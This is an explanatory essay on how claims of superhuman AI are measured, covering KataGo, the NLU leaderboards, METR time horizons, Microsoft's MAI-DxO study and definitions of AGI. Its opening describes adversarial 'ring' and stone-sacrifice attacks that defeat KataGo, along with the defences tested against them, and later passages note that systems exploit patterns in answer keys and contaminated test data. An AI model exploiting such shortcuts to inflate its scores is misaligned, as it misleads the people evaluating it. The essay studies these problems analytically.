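KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. KataGo learned to defeat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against an improved version of KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues retested this defence and tested two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

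One of the other two defences was a nine-round training contest. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the current adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

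| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defender | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other three results came from variants of the ring attack. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had not learned the general idea.

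The defences made KataGo harder to attack. After the nine-round contest, one adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A different adversary still won 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little compute, so they think training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect KataGo. Their results do not cover versions released after May 2024.

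### Superhuman on average or against every opponent

These results led people to disagree about whether Go programs should still be called superhuman. The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that they probably shouldn't, since strong human players can beat them. David Wu, who created KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that such programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attacks, now prefers the term "typically superhuman".

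A program is superhuman on average if it scores better than the best human does against the usual mix of opponents. Ratings measure performance by this standard, which KataGo easily meets. A program is superhuman against every opponent if it does at least as well against each one as any human would. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked fails this standard, because it lost almost every game to an adversary that a novice could beat. A high rating cannot show that a program meets the second standard, because the program may not yet have played the opponent that would expose a weakness.

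Which standard matters depends on how people use the system. Someone who wants a strong practice partner can ignore a trap that almost never arises by chance, but someone who bets money on KataGo against all comers has to worry about it, because opponents would have a reason to look for it. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about automated financial trading. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result does not show that every superhuman system has a similar weakness.

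The comparison with humans is not entirely fair to KataGo, because nobody has trained a program for thousands of days of computing time against a frozen copy of a human champion. Such a program might find weaknesses too. But a champion who lost to the ring attack would watch for it in the next game, while KataGo could not learn between games in these experiments. Tseng and colleagues suggest that one possible defence is to update the program while its opponents are still searching for a way to beat it.

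## Comparing models with human test scores

We can find out which of two chess engines is stronger by having them play each other. Reading comprehension and medical diagnosis have no such contest, so researchers give people and models the same questions and compare the scores. The result depends heavily on the human baseline: who took the test, how hard they tried, what they could look up, and whether the answer key was right.

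### The language-understanding leaderboards

Claims of superhuman performance by language models first became common on leaderboards, public rankings of the systems that research teams submit to a benchmark. Two of the best known were for SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Each question in SQuAD, released in 2016, comes with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is a stretch of words in that paragraph. A second version, from 2018, added questions that the paragraph does not answer. SuperGLUE is a collection of tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that systems built on BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored nearly 20 points below humans. By 2023, the human score had dropped to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and thirtieth on the one for SQuAD's second version.

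*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores on natural-language understanding (NLU) tests came from. The best systems beat the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. Five of the ten show how much the methods for obtaining human scores varied.

| Task | Source of the human score | Pay per hour | Humans | Best system |
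|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | Average of individual scores | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | Majority vote of five people | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Majority vote of five people | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: which answers about a passage are right? | Majority vote of four native speakers | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
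| ReCoRD: fill a gap using a passage and common sense | 2,257 online workers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay led to careless work, especially on ReCoRD. The workers who set the human score for the first version of SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. It is unclear how much low pay lowered the human scores, because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

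People and systems often answered different questions. The systems took each full test, while people took a sample. For BoolQ, that sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the total, so the best system's 3.4-point lead over people could easily be due to chance.

On most tasks, the human score came from a small group's majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. WiC averaged individual scores instead. People still beat the best system at WiC, and a vote would probably have widened their lead. SQuAD's first version could understate human ability because it treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the key. Someone who highlighted "late in 1943" where the others chose "1943" would have received no exact-match credit despite understanding the paragraph.

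The answer keys also contained errors. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key to a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses points on such questions, but a system may not, because it trains on thousands of similar examples and can learn patterns that predict the key without explaining the answer.

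Researchers had already found such patterns in tests like RTE. Models that saw only the second sentence of each pair did better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Workers who had to write a sentence contradicting the first one often used a negative word, which hinted at the answer. Overlap between training and test questions can have an even larger effect. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the model BART scored 76% on questions it had seen in training, but below 2% when both the question and its answer were new.

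Developers had also trained the leading systems specifically for these tasks. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored 58 on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, while people scored 100. A superhuman score on a leaderboard therefore did not imply that general-purpose models could also outscore people.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the comparisons were too flawed to show either that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. They recommended training and paying people properly, balancing easy and hard questions, and publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate the best individual's score as well as the average. They also wanted systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman. Explanations might expose shortcuts, but requiring them is a stricter standard than the one used in chess, where Stockfish is superhuman without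 explaining its moves.

### A scale for the whole world population

Even a carefully collected baseline describes one group of people on one test. When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, researchers have to recruit people all over again. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose rating every question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. The level of a question is

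L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer correctly under exam conditions, and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If 1 person in 1,000 can answer a question and B is 10, then L = −log₁₀(0.001) = 3. A question that half the world can answer is at level 0.3, and one that everybody can answer is at level 0. (With B = 2 the level would be in bits, a unit that other proposals also use for difficulty.)

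Levels would make different benchmarks comparable. Saying that a system reliably solves level-3 reasoning problems, which about one person in 1,000 can solve, is much more informative than calling it "human level". The scale rates each ability separately, so a system might be at level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in attention.

To build it, Romero and colleagues collected text-only questions for which human success rates were already public. The questions came from the school surveys PISA and TIMSS, a set of 25 reasoning questions called ICAR, a 13-question test from the health study UK Biobank, and 401 questions from ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for language models. A language model then used a published set of descriptions to rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities, from 0 to 5 or more.

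None of these groups of test-takers represents the world's population. PISA, for example, tests 15-year-olds, who have had less time to forget their school mathematics than most adults. Romero and colleagues therefore asked five language models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4, to adjust the success rates. Each model received the question, the right answer, the test-takers' success rate, and descriptions of the test-takers and the target population. It had to estimate the target population's success rate, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. The researchers used 27 wordings of the request to see whether the phrasing affected the estimates.

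Because no representative sample of the world has taken these tests, the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.92 and 0.98. On TIMSS, which covers many countries and subjects, the average error was 12 to 16 percentage points and the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.7.

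A simpler method is to use the subgroup's success rate without adjustment. On ICAR this gave a correlation of about 0.95 and an average error of 6.8 points, so the language models roughly halved the error. But on TIMSS, the test that most resembles the real problem of extrapolating across countries and school systems, the unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, higher than that of the models' estimates. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases. They expect better models and more data to reduce the errors.

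The average error is also a poor guide to accuracy on very hard questions, which matter most for claims of superhuman ability. An error of 3 percentage points hardly changes the level of a question that half of people can answer. But if only 0.1% of people can answer a question and a model estimates 3.1%, the question drops from level 3 to level 1.5. Language models would also help set the scale that people use to judge them, so if the models make the same mistakes about what humans find hard, those mistakes could go unnoticed.

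The adjusted success rates showed a problem with the original ratings, which used a base (B) of 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues estimated a base of about 32 for volume (how much material a question involves), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. With a base of 5, one person in 125 can answer a level-3 question, while with a base of 32, about one in 33,000 can. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions with high ratings were hardly more difficult for people than questions with low ones.

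The formula also has a ceiling. There are about 8 billion people, so with B = 10 a question that exactly one of them can answer is at about level 9.9. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the level is infinite. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a problem slightly too hard for the best person from a much harder one. It also counts only individuals, although teams solve many problems that no individual could solve alone.

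### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to succeed at half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not need two hours to do a two-hour task.

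METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

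P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task as an opponent whose rating increases with the logarithm of its length.

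Some tasks were much harder for GPT-5 than their human times suggested. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied this mismatch using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but Fithian used a curve that could bend. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

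METR's original data showed the horizon of leading models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

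A model with a one-week horizon is not necessarily superhuman, because a skilled person can also do a week's work in a week. The model may be superhuman in speed or cost, but a horizon does not measure either. METR points out that its contractors start each task without knowing the project, like new employees or freelancers. People who already know the project would often need less time, so timing them instead would give the same model a shorter horizon.

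### When tasks outlast the human data

Someone has to finish a task before METR can time it, and long tasks are expensive to time. In January 2026, 31 of METR's 228 tasks had human times of eight hours or more, but METR had measured only 5 of those times and estimated the rest. In May it added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with those tasks. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates too.

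The curve is also harder to fit when a model solves almost everything, because there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls to half. The estimate then depends more on statistical choices. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, the upper end of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the central estimate even after METR added more long tasks.

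*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation. METR treats the average successful time as exact and ignores failed attempts. If only the fastest people finish a task, its recorded time makes it look too easy. Accounting for failures lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Human times that were consistently too high or too low, by as much as people typically differ from one another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not rule out.

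If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Timing a professional on one year-long task would take a year, during which the horizon would grow another tenfold. Researchers would have to guess how long such tasks take, at least when nobody has already done and recorded them.

Most of METR's tasks also have clear goals and answers that a program can check. METR had earlier found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

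In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as those in Google's internal figures. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found a gap when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

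### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing doctors with an AI system called MAI-DxO. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and search the web and 22% for doctors without these aids. It also reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47% on cases from American emergency departments.

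MAI-DxO is software that makes several AI agents act like a panel of doctors. The agents propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh the value of each test against its cost. They run on language models from other companies. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from using stronger models, and the panel added to it. A score of 83% is therefore the result of a particular combination of model and software.

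Chance cannot explain a gap of 47 points, since the standard error of MAI-DxO's score over 304 cases is about 2 points. The advantage was smaller when doctors could use reference materials. MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as those doctors, and nearly four times as accurate as doctors without the materials. An earlier announcement, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), put the system's accuracy at up to 85%, more than four times that of a group of experienced physicians. The group was made up of 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The newer comparison with doctors who could look things up is closer to how doctors work.

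The choice of doctors matters even more. They were primary-care doctors and other generalists, and each worked alone. Sizov notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and none took part. A hospital would send a patient with a rare skin disease to a dermatologist, not to a heart specialist, who might do no better than a generalist. Since MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors, the obvious comparison would have been with a real panel suited to the case.

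Microsoft has a reasonable case for comparing the system with generalists. Dominic King, who leads its health work, says the biggest problem in health care is that demand for medical expertise is outgrowing supply. For patients who can see only a generalist, it is useful to know whether the system would do better than that doctor. The emergency cases are more relevant to these patients than the journal's cases because they are closer to what generalists normally see. On the emergency cases, the gap between the system and the generalists was smaller, at 33 points, but still large.

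The emergency cases also help with contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data. The journal publishes its cases with their diagnoses, so the training data may include some of them. Hospital records are less likely to be included, and MAI-DxO did almost as well on those.

### What "medical superintelligence" adds

Microsoft announced these results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called them an important step towards medical superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means an ability far beyond that of humans across almost all intellectual tasks. A medical version would presumably have to outperform specialists and hospital teams at diagnosis, choosing treatments and following patients over time. The study tested only diagnosis, in a simulation, and compared the AI with generalists. Using the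 term "medical superintelligence" implies a prediction about the untested abilities, for which the study provides no evidence.

A higher score on the same cases would not settle whether a system is superhuman either. Doctors had already established a diagnosis for all 304 cases, so a perfect score would show that one system can do quickly and cheaply what may have taken many specialists. That would be superhuman compared with any single doctor, because nobody is an expert in every field. But if the system recognised a disease that the original doctors had missed, its answer would be marked wrong, as in Manheim's example of the faint cancers.

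The simulation also did not show whether patients would be better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. A correct diagnosis may come too late to help, or may not change the treatment. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* have called for standardised tests based on clinical tasks as complex as real hospital work before hospitals use such systems. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that they consider current benchmarks inadequate for evaluating medical superintelligence.

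Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients in the emergency department and other settings at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the researchers record how patients fare with and without the system's advice, they can judge the system by outcomes instead of by its agreement with doctors.

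## Definitions of general competence and superintelligence

A system could diagnose illness better than every doctor and still be unable to plan a holiday. Researchers usually call a system with roughly a human's range of abilities an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. To test for AGI or superintelligence, evaluators have to choose the tasks, set a standard for each, and decide how to combine results that may vary widely across tasks.

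### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is the best-known attempt to grade general competence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Position* after reviewing nine earlier definitions and tests, including Turing's. They decided that a definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it, and should set out levels of progress instead of a single endpoint.

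"Levels of AGI" grades AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. It classes a system as narrow if it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
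|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
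| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The examples date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues call their placement approximate. For instance, they put Deep Blue and AlphaGo a level below Stockfish, although both had beaten the best human players.

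The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. This partly answers the earlier question about CheXNet, the pneumonia detector, because its rating depends only on how it compares with radiologists. It beat three of four, which suggests that it is Competent, though four people is a small sample.

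Three narrow systems reach the top level. Stockfish plays chess, and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays several board games. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. The world's top scientists cannot predict these shapes as well, but they can check AlphaFold's predictions by measuring real proteins in a laboratory.

Level 5 is the top of the scale, so a system that reaches it can keep improving without changing level, as Stockfish has for years. The level also compares a system with individuals, so a system could reach it by outperforming every engineer while remaining far worse at designing aircraft than a company that does so. Morris and colleagues count abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, as outperforming everyone. But they place a calculator at level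 0 because it isn't AI, although it outperforms everyone at arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with their principle of judging systems by what they can do.

### The benchmark that DeepMind did not build

Assigning a percentile requires a test, but Morris and colleagues did not propose one, so the levels in their table are estimates. They thought designing one was too complex for a single paper and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. They left open which tasks the test should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

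"Levels of AGI" describes a good test as one that would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding and creativity. It would also check whether a system can learn new skills and asks for help when it needs to. The tasks would resemble things people value in real life, even if that made them harder to score automatically. Testers would keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do.

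A tester could fairly easily show that a system is not an AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that a system is an AGI is less clear-cut. Morris and colleagues suggest treating a system as general if it keeps passing new tasks, since any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter in practice. The attacks on KataGo are a reason to doubt this, because its weakness against large rings almost never came up in ordinary play but mattered a great deal once researchers had found it.

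The grade can also depend on who operates the system. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but they add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts needed to get its best results. The operator also affected results in the Turing test, where GPT-4.5 was judged human twice as often when researchers gave it a persona.

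### Two lists of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models in ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. These areas are taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in human test results.

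Each area is worth 10 points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

The total depends on weighting all areas equally. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 57 out of 110, or 52%. The scale also stops at the level of the well-educated adult. A model that knows ten times as much as any person gets the same 10 points for knowledge as one that meets the standard, so even a score of 100 would not show superhuman ability.

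Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that existing tests, including this one, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their proposal, also from Google DeepMind, specifies some of what the levels left open. It uses a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, and would report it separately.

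The procedure gives a system many tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty. Testers should keep them private to prevent contamination and have an independent organisation check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, which produces a profile of ten percentages instead of a single score.

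Equal access to tools is hard to arrange. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose a system's parts and because people use the system as a whole. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone adds better software to it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

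The human sample would represent the adult population on traits such as age and sex, but include only people with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. This group differs greatly from the skilled adults in the levels scheme. If one adult in 10,000 were a research mathematician, a random sample of 1,000 adults would include none about nine times out of ten. A system could therefore outperform 99% of the sample at mathematics, or even all of it, and still be much worse than a professional. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

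The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems. Good tests already exist for some faculties, but the team found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said it was working with academic researchers to fill them.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped write both of its proposals, had earlier defined intelligence without referring to humans at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, consider an agent, which is anything that acts, observes the result and receives rewards. They define its intelligence as its average success across every task that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

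Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game, together with its rule for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with the total reward in each limited to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
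- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

A list of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. A list of a million random digits has high complexity because any program that prints it has to contain the digits.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Suppose agent A collects half the possible reward in the simpler environment and none in the other, while agent B collects 40% in the simpler one and all of it in the more complex one. The two environments together add about 0.00049 to agent A's score and only about 0.00039 to agent B's. A small advantage in a simple environment can therefore outweigh complete mastery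 of a more complex one. Any program for the rules of chess would probably take thousands of bits, so chess alone would hardly affect the score.

Nobody can compute this score, because nobody can compute K. Suppose the shortest known program for some environment is 50 bits long. To prove that it is the shortest possible, one would have to rule out every shorter program. One could start them all and see what they produce, but some might still be running after a year. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. A search may turn up a shorter program and so lower the estimate of K, but in general it can't confirm that the minimum has been reached. The sum also has infinitely many terms. (Some later proposals use complexity measures that a computer can calculate.)

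An imaginary agent called AIXI would achieve the highest possible score. It starts by considering every environment a computer could produce and treats simpler ones as more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions, and always chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. AIXI cannot be computed either. Existing programs approximate it and in principle improve with more computing power, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

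### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

*From AGI to ASI*, another DeepMind paper with both Legg and Hutter among its authors, is about how AI might develop after reaching human level. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to illustrate a continuous scale of intelligence, without trying to calculate it. AGI is a point on that scale, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a point much further up, and AIXI is at the top. They argue that the exact positions of AGI and ASI don't matter for discussing how one might lead to the other, as long as the two are far apart.

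They still use human ability to define roughly where the points are. They define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Competent in the levels scheme. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify.

Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than Level 5. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It would do this on virtually all tasks that matter to people, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation. A system that only matched individual experts at everything would fall between their AGI and their ASI, although they concede it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too.

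Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because human ability changes. People become more capable as their education, textbooks and machines improve, so a system that is better than humans today might not be better than the humans of 2040. Microsoft's study showed a small version of this effect, since doctors did better with reference materials than without them. Without a fixed date, superintelligence would be impossible by definition, because humans could do anything a superintelligent system could by first building one and then asking it. People with 2010 technology could not have built one within the ten years.

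Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that performs as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. This definition wouldn't require a date, but it could be much harder to meet, because people who work with advanced AI may still contribute something useful for a long time. The researchers worried, too, that readers would take it to mean that humans had become obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results are worth having.

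No one could run the comparison they describe. If the group had 30,000 experts who each cost $100,000 a year, testing one problem would take ten years and cost $30 billion, and the experts would have to forget everything invented since 2010. A cheaper substitute is to use problems that a whole field has worked on for decades without solving. If a system solves one, the field's past work serves as the human side of the comparison. But real fields are not perfectly coordinated, and a few such successes would be weak evidence about "virtually all tasks".

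### Measuring how fast a system adapts

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026) that comparing AI with human generality is a mistake. They propose that the field aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

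Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that humans are specialists. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and recognising objects, and people do not notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it.

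Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this view when it came up online. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can learn only a tiny part of what is possible. The dispute is partly about words, since Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can learn an impressive range of things but object to calling that range general.

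Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a general system will lose to specialists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. It shows that no learning method beats any other when their results are averaged equally over all possible problems, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Nearly all of those problems are patternless and nobody wants to solve them, which weakens the argument. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, so learning one can help with another. As evidence, Microsoft's diagnosis system runs on general-purpose language models. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that many such models send each query to specialised parts of the network, and so are specialists internally.

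They argue that a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject most existing definitions for failing at least one of these requirements. In their view, the Legg–Hutter score and the DeepMind levels are not feasible because they require high performance on more tasks than any system with limited resources could manage. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. The feasibility objection is a little unfair to the DeepMind levels, which require good performance on most tasks rather than all possible ones and explicitly include the ability to learn new skills.

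One advantage of adaptation speed as a measure of superhuman ability is that it has no ceiling at the human level. One system could learn in a day what takes a person a year, and the next could learn it in an hour. Adaptation speed can also be measured on tasks that humans cannot do well, such as navigating by echolocation.

But Goldfeder and colleagues do not say how to measure learning speed. Suppose system A scores 60% on a new task after 10 examples and 70% after 1,000, while system B scores 20% after 10 examples and 95% after 1,000. System A learns faster if the required score is 50%, but it may never reach 90%. Testers therefore have to choose a threshold. Human performance is an obvious choice because the definition requires systems to exceed humans, but using it means that testers are again judging systems by comparison with people. Testers would also need to choose a unit of speed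 (hours, examples or computing power) and check what the system knew beforehand, because a model that had practised a thousand similar games would seem to learn the next one very quickly.

The definition also covers only tasks with "utility", and Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what counts as useful. They do not report testing any system. François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills, which they consider the closest to their own, does have a series of tests called ARC-AGI.

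### What uneven abilities do to the definitions

Suppose a system takes a test of 1,000 tasks and does better than every human on 700, reaches the 60th percentile of skilled adults on 200, and fails the other 100 completely. Real models also have very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories.

The levels scheme assigns a general system the highest level it reaches on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues expected that share to be very high but hesitated to give a number. This system is a superintelligence if "most" means 70% of tasks, Competent if it means 90%, and below Competent if it means 95%.

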